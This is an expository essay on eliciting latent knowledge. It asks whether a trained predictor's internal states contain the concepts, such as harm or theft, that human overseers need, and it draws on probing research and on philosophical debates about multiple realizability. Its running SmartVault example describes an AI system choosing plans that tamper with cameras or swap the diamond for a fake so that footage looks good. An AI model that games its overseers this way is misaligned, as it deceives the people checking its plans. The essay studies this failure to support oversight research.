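# Why learned world models might omit the high-level concepts humans need for oversight

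## Predictors, overseers and what it means for a model to contain a concept

A world model is the set of internal states and rules a system uses to predict what it will observe. Engineers now usually train a neural network to forecast text, video or sensor readings rather than write a world model by hand, and training determines which quantities the network tracks. A system trained mainly for such forecasting is a predictor. Its training rewards accurate forecasts, and that reward is not defined in terms of safety, honesty or consent, the concepts people use to judge outcomes.

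That gap matters to anyone who has to approve what an AI system does. An overseer, meaning the person or institution that judges a system's plans or their outcomes, would like to use the world model directly to check whether a plan will hurt anyone. This is possible only if the model contains the concept of hurting someone, and a model can "contain" a concept in several senses.

### The SmartVault

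*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the problem with an imaginary building called the SmartVault. The vault holds a diamond and is run by an AI system, because its many sensors and actuators work together in ways too complicated for the owner to follow. The system's predictor takes in the camera feed and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People rate predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure picks the action sequence whose predicted footage that model rates highest.

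The owner wants to protect the diamond, but the search selects action sequences by how good the camera footage looks. Some of these sequences keep thieves out, while others swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera and produce footage that looks just as good. The owner could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that this would keep working against a system capable of sophisticated plans. They also dislike the prospect of people adding sensor after sensor to protect the diamond from their own security system.

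Their hope lies in the predictor. If it correctly forecasts footage from a camera that someone has tampered with, then the tampering must have left some trace in its computation. So they propose adding a reporter, a component that answers people's questions from the predictor's internal states. (Training may produce a human simulator, which says what a person watching the footage would believe, where the owner wanted a direct translator, which says what the predictor's states imply.)

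The owner and the predictor may also describe the vault in different terms. An ontology is the set of objects, properties and relations a model uses to describe the world. The owner's ontology has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". In one of the examples from Christiano and colleagues, the predictor instead has a variable for every position (x, y, z) in space, recording what is there. A short procedure can translate the predictor's description into the owner's. It searches the positions until it finds the diamond, then checks which of the owner's options covers those coordinates.

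That procedure is a coarse-graining, a rule that groups many detailed states into fewer ones. It produces a high-level variable, a quantity that is determined by the detailed state but can be described without those details. Examples include temperature and whether the diamond is in the room. High-level variables that people use to judge outcomes, such as harm and consent, are evaluative concepts.

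The coordinate example is an easy case because the predictor keeps all the detail and the rule for summarising it is short, but neither is guaranteed. In the worst case that Christiano and colleagues consider, the best predictive model "may simply throw away all of those familiar nodes", leaving it unclear how a person could use the model to answer questions about anything except the footage.

### Four senses of "contain"

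Let Z be a model's internal state, such as a network's activations at some layer, and let C be the concept an overseer asks about. "The model contains C" can mean four different things.

- Z *determines* C if H(C|Z) = 0. H(C|Z) is the conditional entropy: the uncertainty about C, measured in bits and averaged over cases, that remains for someone who knows Z exactly and can compute without limit.
- C is *decodable* from Z if a reader of limited power can compute it from Z.
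- The model *uses* C if changing the way Z encodes C changes the model's output as the concept would require.
- The model *extrapolates from* C if, after a few examples of a new task that depends on C, it generalises along C and not along something else that fits the same examples.

Requiring Z to determine C is a weak condition, because a Z that only stored a copy of the video would meet it whenever the video determines C. However, the network computes Z from its inputs, so Z cannot carry more information about C than the inputs do. If the footage and the planned actions leave open whether the diamond will be stolen, Z can preserve at most the odds of a theft. For real cases, the fair test is therefore whether H(C|Z) is as low as the entropy of C given the raw inputs.

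Whether a concept C can be decoded from a network depends on the method used to read it. The usual method is a probe, a small model trained to read a chosen variable from the network's internal activations. Researchers run the network on inputs for which C is known, record the activations, and fit a simple function, most often a weighted sum, from activations to C. They then test the probe on new inputs. A probe can score well by memorising, so researchers also assign random labels to words and measure how well the probe learns them. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes these control tasks.

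Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned the dependence on a reader into a definition. Fix a family V of functions that the reader may use, each of which takes Z and returns a probability distribution over C. Then

H_V(C|Z) = the smallest average of −log f[Z](C) over all f in V,

which is the lowest expected surprise a reader from that family can reach. If V contains every function, H_V is ordinary conditional entropy, and "decodable" collapses into "determined". If V contains only linear functions with a fixed Gaussian error, the drop in H_V that comes from seeing Z is, up to scale, the R² of a linear regression.

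Their example is an intercepted, encrypted message. The ciphertext contains the enemy's plan, but a reader who cannot break the code learns almost nothing from it. Decrypting the message adds a great deal of information in their sense, though none in the ordinary sense. Similarly, a neural network's later layers cannot contain more information about C than the earlier layers pass on, but they can represent it in a form that a simple reader can use. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives a related measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data.

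### Parity and temperature

Let C be the parity of a thousand fair coin flips stored as 0s and 1s, meaning whether the number of 1s is odd or even. The bits determine C, but anyone who is missing even one of them can only guess. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* points out that any two different parity functions of uniformly random bits are uncorrelated. A single bit is itself a parity function, so no individual bit gives any information about C.

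A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the bits and checks whether it passes a threshold, which makes it what complexity theorists call a threshold gate. Chen, Santhanam and Srinivasan (2018), in *Average-Case Lower Bounds and Satisfiability Algorithms for Small Threshold Circuits*, proved that small, shallow circuits of these gates, including a single gate, agree with parity on at most a fraction 1/2 + 1/n^ε of inputs of length n, for a positive constant ε and large enough n. A plain majority vote is one such gate, and by direct calculation it agrees with the parity of a thousand bits on at most about 51 per cent of inputs.

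A stronger probe could compute the parity exactly. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, recall that a network with one hidden layer of n + 1 units can do this for n bits, so 1,001 units would be enough here. But they prove that the usual kind of training, gradient descent with small random perturbations started from ordinary random weights, will not find the solution in networks of this one-hidden-layer type. For nearly all settings of the weights, the gradient is exponentially small in n, so the training steps amount to a random walk. Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving linear equations, can identify the relevant bits from a number of clean examples roughly proportional to n.

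So "a reader of limited power can compute it" covers two conditions that are easy to confuse. A suitable reader must exist, and people must have a method that will find it.

Temperature is the opposite case. A litre of air holds some 10²² molecules, a far longer list than a thousand bits, but for a gas at rest and in equilibrium, temperature is proportional to the average kinetic energy of the molecules' motion. Leaving out one molecule in a hundred hardly changes the estimate. The form of the data still matters. A linear probe on the raw velocities can't recover the temperature, because reversing every velocity leaves the temperature unchanged but flips the sign of any weighted sum. A linear probe on the squared speeds can recover it by taking an average.

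A trained network has shown this sensitivity to form. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) studied a small language-model-style network trained to produce legal moves in Othello, a board game played with black and white discs. A non-linear probe recovered the board position from the network's activations, but linear probes did poorly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explained that the network's linear code records each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player whose turn it is, not as black or white. With labels of this kind, the linear probes in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) scored between 90.8 and 99.5 per cent, depending on the layer.

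Here too, the concept is a parity of two bits: a disc's colour depends on whether it belongs to the player to move and on which player that is. Someone who had tried only linear probes for black and white would have wrongly concluded that the network kept poor track of the board, because the probes tested for colour while the network represented discs relative to the player to move.

### Readable but idle

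A network can encode information that it does not use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe on the resulting sentence representations still distinguished past from present with about 80 per cent accuracy, against 50 per cent for guessing, and did about as well on networks trained with mixed tenses. Most of the signal came from the pretrained word vectors used to initialise the networks. With random starting vectors, the probe's accuracy on tense fell to the low sixties.

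Philosophers made this distinction earlier. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) illustrates it with tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age but don't represent it, because representing requires a state whose content affects what the system does next. Neuroscientists make a similar distinction. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work on human vision in which researchers could decode the category of an object people saw from large parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people would categorise it.

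Researchers test whether a network uses a variable by interfering with the network's representation of it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) on strings of nested brackets. Predicting a closing bracket requires knowing which opening bracket it must match. A probe could decode the depth of nesting, with a correlation of 0.67 between its estimates and the true depth on the harder versions of the task, but erasing the directions it had found did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the network's attention to the matching opening bracket reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about one point for blocking a random attention link.

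However, when Sharma and colleagues intervened at a different point, on the quantities that decide where attention goes, they found that the depth and distance directions did play a part. A finding that a model doesn't use a concept therefore applies only to the place where researchers looked.

The choice of layer matters in larger models too. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examines how a language model handles a user's expertise when it has to infer this from the conversation. A probe reads the expertise best at layer 8, but changing it there has no effect on the output. Changes begin to affect the output near layer 36, where a probe can read little of it. The study covers only one model and 28 base conversations, so the exact layer numbers deserve little weight, but a monitor at the most readable layer would have tracked a signal that had no effect on the output.

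A model can also contain information that its answers don't show. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a minimal case in which a model always answers "class zero", even though its score for the other class reveals the correct answer exactly. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) studies a gap of this kind in language models that answer yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. It measures the gap as the accuracy of a linear readout from the hidden state minus the accuracy of the model's stated answer. An overseer who relies only on such a model's answers will sometimes miss information that the model contains.

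A model may encode a concept without using it to extrapolate. Suppose the SmartVault's owner retrains the predictor on thirty past incidents to forecast whether the insurer will pay out, which depends on whether the diamond is gone. In all thirty, the footage correctly showed whether the diamond was still in the room. One model might base its predictions for new cases on the diamond's location, and another on its appearance on camera. Both would fit the thirty incidents, but their predictions would differ the first time someone replaced the diamond with a fake. A probe for location might still succeed on both models, because several descriptions of the same situation can be decodable at once. This is partly why *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang et al., 2025) tests for extrapolation directly, with an "inductive bias probe".

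### When a model has learned a world model

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the most careful definition so far of what researchers claim when they report a "world model" inside a network. It uses the term more narrowly than the definition at the start of this section, to mean a simplified picture of the world's current state that can be read from the network's activations.

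Their set-up has a world W, and an observation function α that turns it into input data X. The network maps X to an internal state Z by a function f₁, and Z to an output Y by a function f₂. Z contains a world model M if there are two functions, φ from the world to M and g from the internal state to M, such that

φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α.

In the SmartVault, M could be the diamond's whereabouts. Then φ is what an honest witness in the room would report, and g is a probe. The equation says that observing the room through the camera, running the first part of the network and applying the probe gives the witness's answer. (Networks are rarely exact, so Li and colleagues accept a good approximation.)

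Both functions must come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. Otherwise the definition is empty, because any function of Z would count as a model of something. If g is very complicated, its success is mainly evidence that the input contained the answer and that f₁ preserved it. This is the "determined" sense, which Li and colleagues rightly consider a weak claim about what a network has learned.

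Restricting the functions still leaves trivial cases, and the paper's main contribution is to rule them out. The world model may already be in the input. For example, tables of which words occur near which others contain a rough linear model of geography and social relations, so we learn little about a network trained on such tables by finding that model inside it. A theorem of Floris Takens gives another example. If a system with n dimensions evolves smoothly, 2n + 1 successive readings of a single number from it are in general enough to reconstruct its full state, up to a smooth distortion. A network trained on that series could appear to have discovered hidden dimensions that were already in its input. Li and colleagues therefore call a world model *learned* only if no equally simple function can compute it directly from X.

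The training task may also force a network to represent a concept, as when people train it to label the sentiment of reviews. A world model is *emergent* only if no equally simple function can compute it from the output Y. It is *causal* if its value predicts some aspect of what the network goes on to do. One example is a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked whether the review was favourable. The researchers who found the neuron could make the network write positive or negative text by fixing the neuron's value.

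*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that a linear probe can usually read off the variables behind a network's input even when the network is untrained and its weights are random, provided it is wide enough. In a simulation with two hidden coordinates, about a hundred random units were enough for a near-perfect readout. The two coordinates accounted for about 99 per cent of the activity in a network trained with a penalty on large weights, but only roughly 20 per cent in the random one. Kutluozen and colleagues also recommend training a probe under one set of conditions and testing it under another, because that test is harder to pass by luck.

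Li and colleagues' basic definition of a world model corresponds to decodability among the four senses, but it also requires that people can make sense of the variable. Their causal condition is a version of use. They have no counterpart to extrapolation because they deliberately define a world model by a network's internals, not its behaviour. They point out that a lookup table of move sequences could predict tic-tac-toe perfectly, but that it would be unhelpful to say the table has a model of the game. They also leave out the modelling of actions, which matters for the SmartVault because its predictor is there to forecast what a plan would lead to.

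If the raw camera feed already showed plainly where the diamond was, a scientist would find the probe's success trivial, but the owner, as overseer, would be delighted. The "learned" condition still matters to the owner, because a probe's success on a concept that is obvious in the data is poor evidence that it will succeed on one that isn't. In all the troubling SmartVault cases, the output is a reassuring picture that doesn't reveal where the diamond is, so the owner needs something close to an emergent world model.

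Philosophical accounts of representation require more than any single sense of containing a concept. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a part in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about both the city's streets and the ink the printer had in stock, but a walker uses only the information about the streets, so for the walker the map represents only the streets. Christiano and colleagues decline to define what a model "knows", but they list similar informal signs. One of these, which combines decodability with use, is that a feature of the computation is robustly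 correlated with the fact in question and this correlation is why the model predicts as well as it does.

### Missing, or out of reach

When an overseer fails to get a concept out of a predictor, there are two quite different explanations.

The concept may be absent, meaning that the inputs contained information about C but Z did not keep it. No reader can then recover it from Z, however powerful. In the SmartVault, this could happen if a plan lets a robber fix a photograph of the diamond over the lens. From then on the footage is the same whether the robber takes the diamond or leaves it. A predictor scored on footage has to register the photograph, but working out what happens behind it does not improve the score. Accurate forecasts therefore require some trace of the tampering, but they don't require the predictor to represent whether the diamond is still there. A trace of the tampering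 may be enough for the owner, since a warning about the photograph is a good reason to reject the plan. The example is lucky in this respect, because the concept the predictor must keep is a good proxy for the one the owner cares about.

The concept may instead be present, in that Z determines C, but the overseer has no way to read it. Every reader that works may take too much compute to run. There may be a reader that takes little compute but that training will not find, as with parity. Or people may be able to label only the situations they already understand, where a reader that tracks C gives the same answers as one that tracks appearances.

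A probe can fail because the network discarded the concept or because the concept is in Z but the probe cannot read it, which is one reason people confuse the two explanations. The remedies differ. Better tools for reading a network cannot recover a concept it has discarded, so the overseer has to change what the predictor learns from or what it must predict. If the concept is already in Z, more training data for the predictor may not help the overseer read it.

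Christiano and colleagues imagine several mismatches between a predictor's concepts and those of its overseers. If a predictor models the world as atoms and its overseers think in solid objects, the objects' positions are in the predictor somewhere, and the difficulty is translation. A more worrying predictor makes long-range forecasts from unfamiliar principles of sociology, with no reference to what any individual wants. Christiano and colleagues expect that a translation into facts about individuals would still be possible, but that seems right only to the extent that what individuals want affects what the predictor has to forecast. They most fear messier mismatches, where people would not recognise the predictor's internal variables as abstractions of any kind. In those cases, nobody can say in advance whether the human concept would be missing or would only need translating.

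## Multiple realizability and the limits of a complete low-level description

Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about a problem similar to the overseer's. Suppose someone had a complete physical description of a town, covering every particle. The words "pain", "price" and "promise" would not appear in it. Would this person be missing something about the town, and could they find the pains and prices in the description?

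Sometimes a short dictionary would be enough to translate a low-level description into human concepts. Millikan (2021), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, gives the example of cooks who know that baking soda bubbles when mixed with something sour. Chemists explain this by identifying baking soda with NaHCO₃, the sour taste with hydrogen ions and the gas in the bubbles with carbon dioxide, and then deriving the release of the gas from what they know about chemical bonds. Each of the cook's terms corresponds to one of the chemist's. Philosophers call this kind of explanation *reduction*. If a predictor's ontology always matched ours in this way, an overseer would need only the dictionary.

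### Pain in an octopus

Many philosophers of mind in the 1960s expected mental states to reduce to brain states. Pain, for instance, might turn out to be the firing of a certain type of nerve fibre. In *The nature of mental states*, which first appeared in 1967, Putnam (1975) argued on empirical grounds that this was unlikely. He did not object to the idea in principle, because different concepts can refer to the same thing. The temperature of a gas is its average molecular energy, even though the two concepts differ.

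The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* puts the argument in a standard form, which comes to this:

1. Distinct physical kinds can realize one and the same mental kind. (A physical state realizes pain in a creature if the creature's pain consists in being in that state.)
2. If distinct physical kinds can realize a mental kind, then the mental kind is not identical to any one of them.
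3. So at least some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

The second premise follows from what identity means. Weighing one kilogram and weighing 2.2 pounds are the same property, so nothing can have one without the other. If one person's pains consist in one type of nerve firing and another person's in a different type, pain can't be identical to either type. Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends almost entirely on the first premise, the claim of multiple realizability.

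Putnam supports multiple realizability by listing what his opponents would have to find. They need a physical-chemical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses are all in whenever they feel pain. Any extraterrestrial that feels pain must be in that state too, and no physically possible creature that can't feel pain may ever be in it. Putnam admits that such a state might exist. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately but have almost the same structure, so perhaps evolution always arrives at the same physical basis for pain. He calls this "an ambitious hypothesis". His opponents also need a shared physical basis for every other psychological state, because their theory covers them all. A single state, such as hunger, with different physical bases in a mammal and an octopus would refute the theory.

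Putnam's opponents could easily reply by defining "A or B" as a single physical state, where A is the mammal's state and B is the octopus's. Putnam thought nobody had to take this seriously, but much of the later debate is about whether he was right.

### Money has no physical definition

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument from psychology to every science above basic physics. His target was the doctrine that all these "special" sciences must eventually reduce to physics. (His subtitle, which calls the disunity of science a working hypothesis, answers Oppenheim and Putnam, in *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis*, so Putnam had by then changed sides.)

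Fodor works with a strict notion of reduction that goes back to the philosopher Ernest Nagel. Take a law of some special science, "S₁ situations bring about S₂ situations". To reduce it, a scientist needs a physical law and two *bridge laws* that connect the vocabularies:

S₁ ↔ P₁, S₂ ↔ P₂, and P₁ → P₂.

The original law S₁ → S₂ then follows. The cook's law about baking soda fits this pattern.

Now consider Gresham's law in economics, the old observation that bad money drives out good: if debased coins and sound ones circulate at the same face value, people spend the debased ones and hoard the rest. To reduce it, we would need a physical predicate that applies to all monetary exchanges and to nothing else. However, some exchanges involve strings of wampum, some involve dollar bills, and some involve signing a cheque. Each of these is a physical event with a true description in the language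 of physics. But a description that covers all of them would be what Fodor calls "wildly disjunctive":

S ↔ P₁ or P₂ or … or Pₙ,

where the entries have nothing of physical interest in common.

Fodor thinks this can't be a bridge law, because the right-hand side doesn't name a natural kind of physics. A natural kind is, roughly, a category that appears in a science's laws. Many true descriptions don't name one. For example, many objects have at some time travelled to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, but no science has a law about them. A bridge law must also hold for every possible monetary exchange, including those in currencies nobody has invented yet. Fodor imagines an immortal "econophysicist" who waits until the end of history and then finds a physical predicate that fits every exchange that ever took place. The predicate would be accurate, but we could only establish this by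 checking the exchanges one by one, and we couldn't rely on it for exchanges that never happened.

A reductionist can reply that each entry on the list has its own physical law, with P₁ leading to one outcome and P₂ to another, and that these laws can be joined into one large law. Fodor answers with a counterexample. It is a law that sunlight on green plants causes them to make carbohydrate, and a law that friction causes heat, but he doesn't think it is a law that either sunlight on plants or friction causes either carbohydrate or heat. This rests on an intuition about what counts as a law, and he concedes that anyone who rejects it can do so but must then find another account of natural kinds.

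Fodor still accepts *token physicalism*, the claim that every event any science talks about, including an exchange of money, is a physical event. Physics therefore covers everything that happens on a market day, but it has no category that groups these events the way economics does. Fodor also denies that we need the special sciences only because particles are too small to see. Even if brains were on the outside of our heads, we would still need psychology to tell us which of the things we saw belonged together.

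Because the special sciences group physically different things together, their laws have exceptions. Economists could remove these exceptions by treating each physical form of money as a separate kind, but they could then no longer say anything about money in general.

The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn gave an example closer to everyday prediction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. A pedestrian in the United States sees a car crash, runs to a phone and dials a 9 and then a 1. Almost anyone can predict the next digit. A physiologist who traced this person's nerves and muscles would explain one way of learning the emergency number, one way of noticing the crash and one way of pressing the keys. That explanation would omit the generalisation that people who know the number and see an emergency will dial it.

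### Kim's jade

Jaegwon Kim used multiple realizability to argue against the philosophers who relied on it. In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992), he compares pain to jade, which people once took for a single mineral but is actually two, jadeite and nephrite. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* sets out the argument. Suppose we examine a pile of jadeite and every piece is green. This supports "all jadeite is green". Every piece is also jade, so if generalisations about jade work like ordinary laws, the pile also supports "all jade is green". But that entails "all nephrite is green", and we haven't examined any nephrite. Kim concludes that evidence doesn't support generalisations about jade in the way it supports laws.

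So defenders of multiple realizability face a dilemma. If the physical states behind pain are as different as they claim, then pain is like jade. Observations of human pain would tell us nothing about pain in octopuses, and mental kinds would be, in Kim's words, "disqualified as proper scientific kinds" (quoted in McClamrock's *Emergence Unscathed*, which rejects the claim). If the physical states are similar enough for one creature's pain to be evidence about another's, then reductionists can look for the physical property they share, and the case for irreducibility weakens.

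Kim accepts that there is no general reduction of pain, and proposes many local ones: a physical account of pain in humans, another of pain in octopuses, and so on. Temperature is the favourite precedent. In a gas it corresponds to the average kinetic energy of the molecules. In a solid the molecules can only vibrate around fixed positions, so the formula is different, and even a vacuum has a temperature, though it contains no molecules at all. Philosophers of science still treat the reduction of thermodynamics as a textbook success. (Physicists also have a definition that covers all these cases, based on how a system's entropy changes with its energy, so the realizers of temperature do have something in common, though it is rather abstract.)

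Kim acknowledges a weak point in the jade argument. "Emeralds in the northern hemisphere or elsewhere" is also an "or" phrase, but it picks out exactly the emeralds, and evidence from northern emeralds still supports generalisations about southern ones. An "or" phrase can therefore support a generalisation if the things it lists are alike in the respects that the generalisation depends on. We can't infer from the jade example whether the realizers of pain are alike in those respects.

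Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, argues that much, but not all, of the case against reduction survives Kim's critique. The laws of nature limit how one can build a thinker, because a real object, unlike a cartoon teacup, needs a great deal of structure to think or talk. Anything that qualifies as pain must produce roughly the right effects, so its realizers must be alike at least to that extent. This is right, but it guarantees only the similarities that the definition of pain already requires.

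Fodor, in answering Kim, asked the question that Loewer (2009) took as a title, *Why is there anything except physics?* According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor argued in 1997 that scientists should prefer the strongest generalisation their evidence supports. "Creatures in pain avoid whatever caused it" applies to every creature that feels pain, including those nobody has met. A version that listed the physical realizers of pain would have to end in "or…", because nobody knows how the list continues, and so it would be weaker. Fodor recognises that this is a reason to bet on laws without open-ended lists, but that it doesn't rule out laws with them.

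Neither reply removes the practical worry about samples in the jade example. Suppose researchers train a probe to recognise payments in a predictor's activations, using only card transactions as examples of payments. A perfect score on new card transactions gives them little evidence about barter or cryptocurrency. Whether the probe works on those cases depends on whether the predictor represents them and card transactions alike, which can't be determined by arguing philosophically that payment is a legitimate kind.

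### Depth against breadth

Elliott Sober questioned a different step, Putnam's claim that the more general explanation is the better one, in a 1999 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. Sober replied that science "aims for depth as well as breadth", and that no objective rule ranks one above the other. An economist's account of a bank run applies to many bank runs, while a physicist's account of one run, if anybody could write it, would show in far more detail why it went as it did.

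Sober also points out that believers in multiple realizability already assume that the low-level facts fix the high-level ones. He argues that this commits them to the view that physical effects have only physical causes. If we explain events by citing their causes, then physics can in principle explain every individual event, which no other science can do. He calls this "reductionism of a sort".

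The same goes for laws. In Fodor's scheme, a high-level law S₁ → S₂ rests on a collection of physical laws, each linking one realizer of S₁ to some outcome. Together they explain why the high-level law holds where it does and why it sometimes fails. Fodor says that uncovering such mechanisms is the real point of reduction, so he and Sober disagree less than they appear to. Both think that physical descriptions cover every case but don't group the cases as economists do. They disagree about how much that grouping is worth.

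### How varied are real cases?

Other critics question the first premise. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that philosophers describe psychological states in less detail than brain states. Philosophers describe pain or hunger so loosely that a human and an octopus count as being in the same state, but describe the two brains so finely that any difference counts. According to Bechtel and Mundale, psychological states and brain states correspond when both are described at the same level of detail. Neuroscientists study human vision by experimenting on macaques, which would make little sense if the same visual function had a different basis in each species.

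Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro developed the most detailed version of this doubt in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). They require multiple realizations to be "differently the same", which means that they perform the same function and that the physical differences between them are part of how each performs it. Camera eyes and compound eyes pass this test. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour, or only in whether they are made of steel or aluminium, are not two realizations of a corkscrew in any interesting sense, because the difference doesn't affect how they remove corks.

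Many famous examples do not qualify as multiple realization. In one experiment, researchers redirected the visual nerves of developing ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The ferrets could see, but noticeably worse than normal ferrets, so the different wiring came with a different function rather than giving the same function a second physical basis. Polger and Shapiro conclude that multiple realization does occur but is much rarer than philosophers have assumed.

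Their critics think the test is too strict. Mazviita Chirimuuta objects that it would probably exclude many cases of biological robustness, in which an organism keeps performing a function after its parts change. The question of how much detail to include also recurs. John Bickle argued that a chain of molecular signals that fruit flies, sea slugs and mice all need to turn short-term memories into long-term ones is a single physical basis for that process. Ken Aizawa answered that the proteins in the chain differ between species.

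This evidence is about brains, mostly ones that share ancestors, so the physical similarities are not very surprising. It has much less bearing on money, Fodor's main example, because wampum and cheques have no common ancestor that would make them physically alike. Alarm clocks also vary physically, since they can run on a spring, a battery or sunlight. The doubts about pain may well be justified, but money is still about as varied as Fodor said, and harm and consent seem more like money than eyesight in this respect.

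### Martians on Wall Street

Everything so far concerns which categories a science should have. Robert Nozick raised a question about beings who can do without such categories, and Dennett (1981) discusses it in *True Believers* while defending a theory of belief. Dennett holds that to have beliefs is to be a system whose behaviour people can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, a strategy he calls the *intentional stance*.

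Nozick's objection was roughly this. Suppose Martians arrive who are as far above us as clever engineers are above a thermostat. They see Wall Street as a swarm of subatomic particles, and they are such good physicists that they can predict, days in advance, the ink marks that will record the closing Dow Jones average, without needing the concepts of a broker, a bid or a sell order. To them, we would no more be believers than a thermostat is. So we seem to have beliefs only from the point of view of observers who share our limitations.

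Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something "perfectly objective". Suppose a broker phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians predict the exact movements of the broker's fingers and the exact vibrations of the vocal cords. But countless other movements and vibrations, or a different broker altogether, would have had the same effect on the market. Someone who doesn't see this hasn't understood the market, just as someone who doesn't know that various devices can serve as a spark plug hasn't understood an engine. (Dennett's later essay "Real Patterns" develops the idea.)

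Dennett then imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling. Both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. She greets someone she calls dear, asks whether he is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up a bottle of wine and drive carefully. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop in the drive within the hour and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating a vast number of interactions, including the braking at an intersection five miles away that prevents a collision. Dennett says the Earthling's success would look like magic to the Martian.

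In the broker example, the Martians seem to lack a summary that would save computation, more than they lack knowledge. A Martian with unlimited computing power can find the effect of any substitution by rerunning the morning with another finger, voice or broker and seeing what happens to the price. If it never groups these runs together, it has no general statement that covers them, but it could still work out any consequence of that statement case by case.

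However, no two of the Martian's runs end with the particles in the same places. To conclude that a change of broker made no difference, the Martian has to ignore nearly everything about how the world ended up and look only at the price. This is easy in Nozick's example because the question is about the figures on the tape. Those figures are already a high-level variable, since many different blots of ink make the same numeral. The category "sell order" emerges from the reruns only after someone has decided which differences in the outcome matter.

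The telephone call example shows that high-level concepts also reduce how much a predictor must observe. The Earthling needs a few seconds of speech, whereas the Martian needs the position of every car for miles around. A fairer contest would give both of them only the sound in the kitchen. The Martian would then have to consider every arrangement of the town that is compatible with that sound, weight each by its probability, and simulate them all. With unlimited computation and sensible starting probabilities, it would predict at least as well as the Earthling without the concept of an invitation to dinner, but with any realistic amount of computation it could not make a useful prediction. Dennett's claims on this point are about what is possible in practice, since he says that no "practical extension of physics or biology" could make such predictions.

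An audience member in Oxford raised another difficulty. The Earthling is also made of particles, so the Martian could predict the Earthling's prediction and would not be surprised by it. Dennett answers that the Martian would still be baffled that a machine so isolated from the relevant events had produced a true sentence. That is a good answer, but it assumes that the Martian can recognise a true sentence. Dennett himself calls this a serious flaw in the story. A being that makes bets and compares predictions already treats itself and its opponent as having beliefs, so the Martian can't lack the concept of belief, though it may fail to apply it to us.

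An AI predictor need not make bets or discuss its predictions with anyone. A network that forecasts camera footage does neither, so Dennett's argument doesn't guarantee that it has the concept of belief. It is more like Nozick's original Martians, who only calculate.

### From physics to a trained predictor

Philosophers on both sides of the reduction debate mostly accept *supervenience*, the claim that two situations can't differ in some high-level respect without also differing in some low-level one. If W is the complete physical state of the world and C is a high-level concept, this means that W determines C, or H(C|W) = 0.

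W may have to be very complete, covering the past as well as the present. A banknote and a perfect forgery could match atom for atom, and only the banknote is money because of where it came from. Whether the diamond in the SmartVault is the owner's or a flawless copy also depends on its history, so a full description of the vault today might not settle the question. A predictor's internal state Z contains much less information than W, because the network computes it from camera footage and keeps what helps with forecasting. Supervenience therefore guarantees that the Martians' description determines the concept, but not that Z does.

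Even where Z does determine the concept, Fodor's argument doesn't prove that nobody could decode it. Decoding depends on whether there is a manageable rule for sorting the realizers and a way to find it, not on how many realizers there are. Temperature and parity both have vast numbers of realizers, yet temperature is easy to read out and parity is hard. Fodor showed that the rule for money won't be a kind that physics recognises, but it could still be a program of reasonable size. People recognise sales every day from light and sound, so a rule that fits inside a human brain must exist, at least for the sales people can observe.

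Our expectations of such a rule depend on which position is right. If Polger and Shapiro are right about minds, states that share a function will often share a mechanism, and a probe that works on one species or type of system has a fair chance of working on the next. If Kim is right, the overseer should expect many separate local concepts and will need examples of each. The hard cases are those that fall under a concept nobody has sampled, and an overseer who doesn't know how many concepts there are can't tell when the sampling is finished.

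Sober's argument and the Martian example both suggest that a predictor needn't *use* the concept. With full information and unlimited computation, it could forecast everything from the physics without ever grouping sell orders together.

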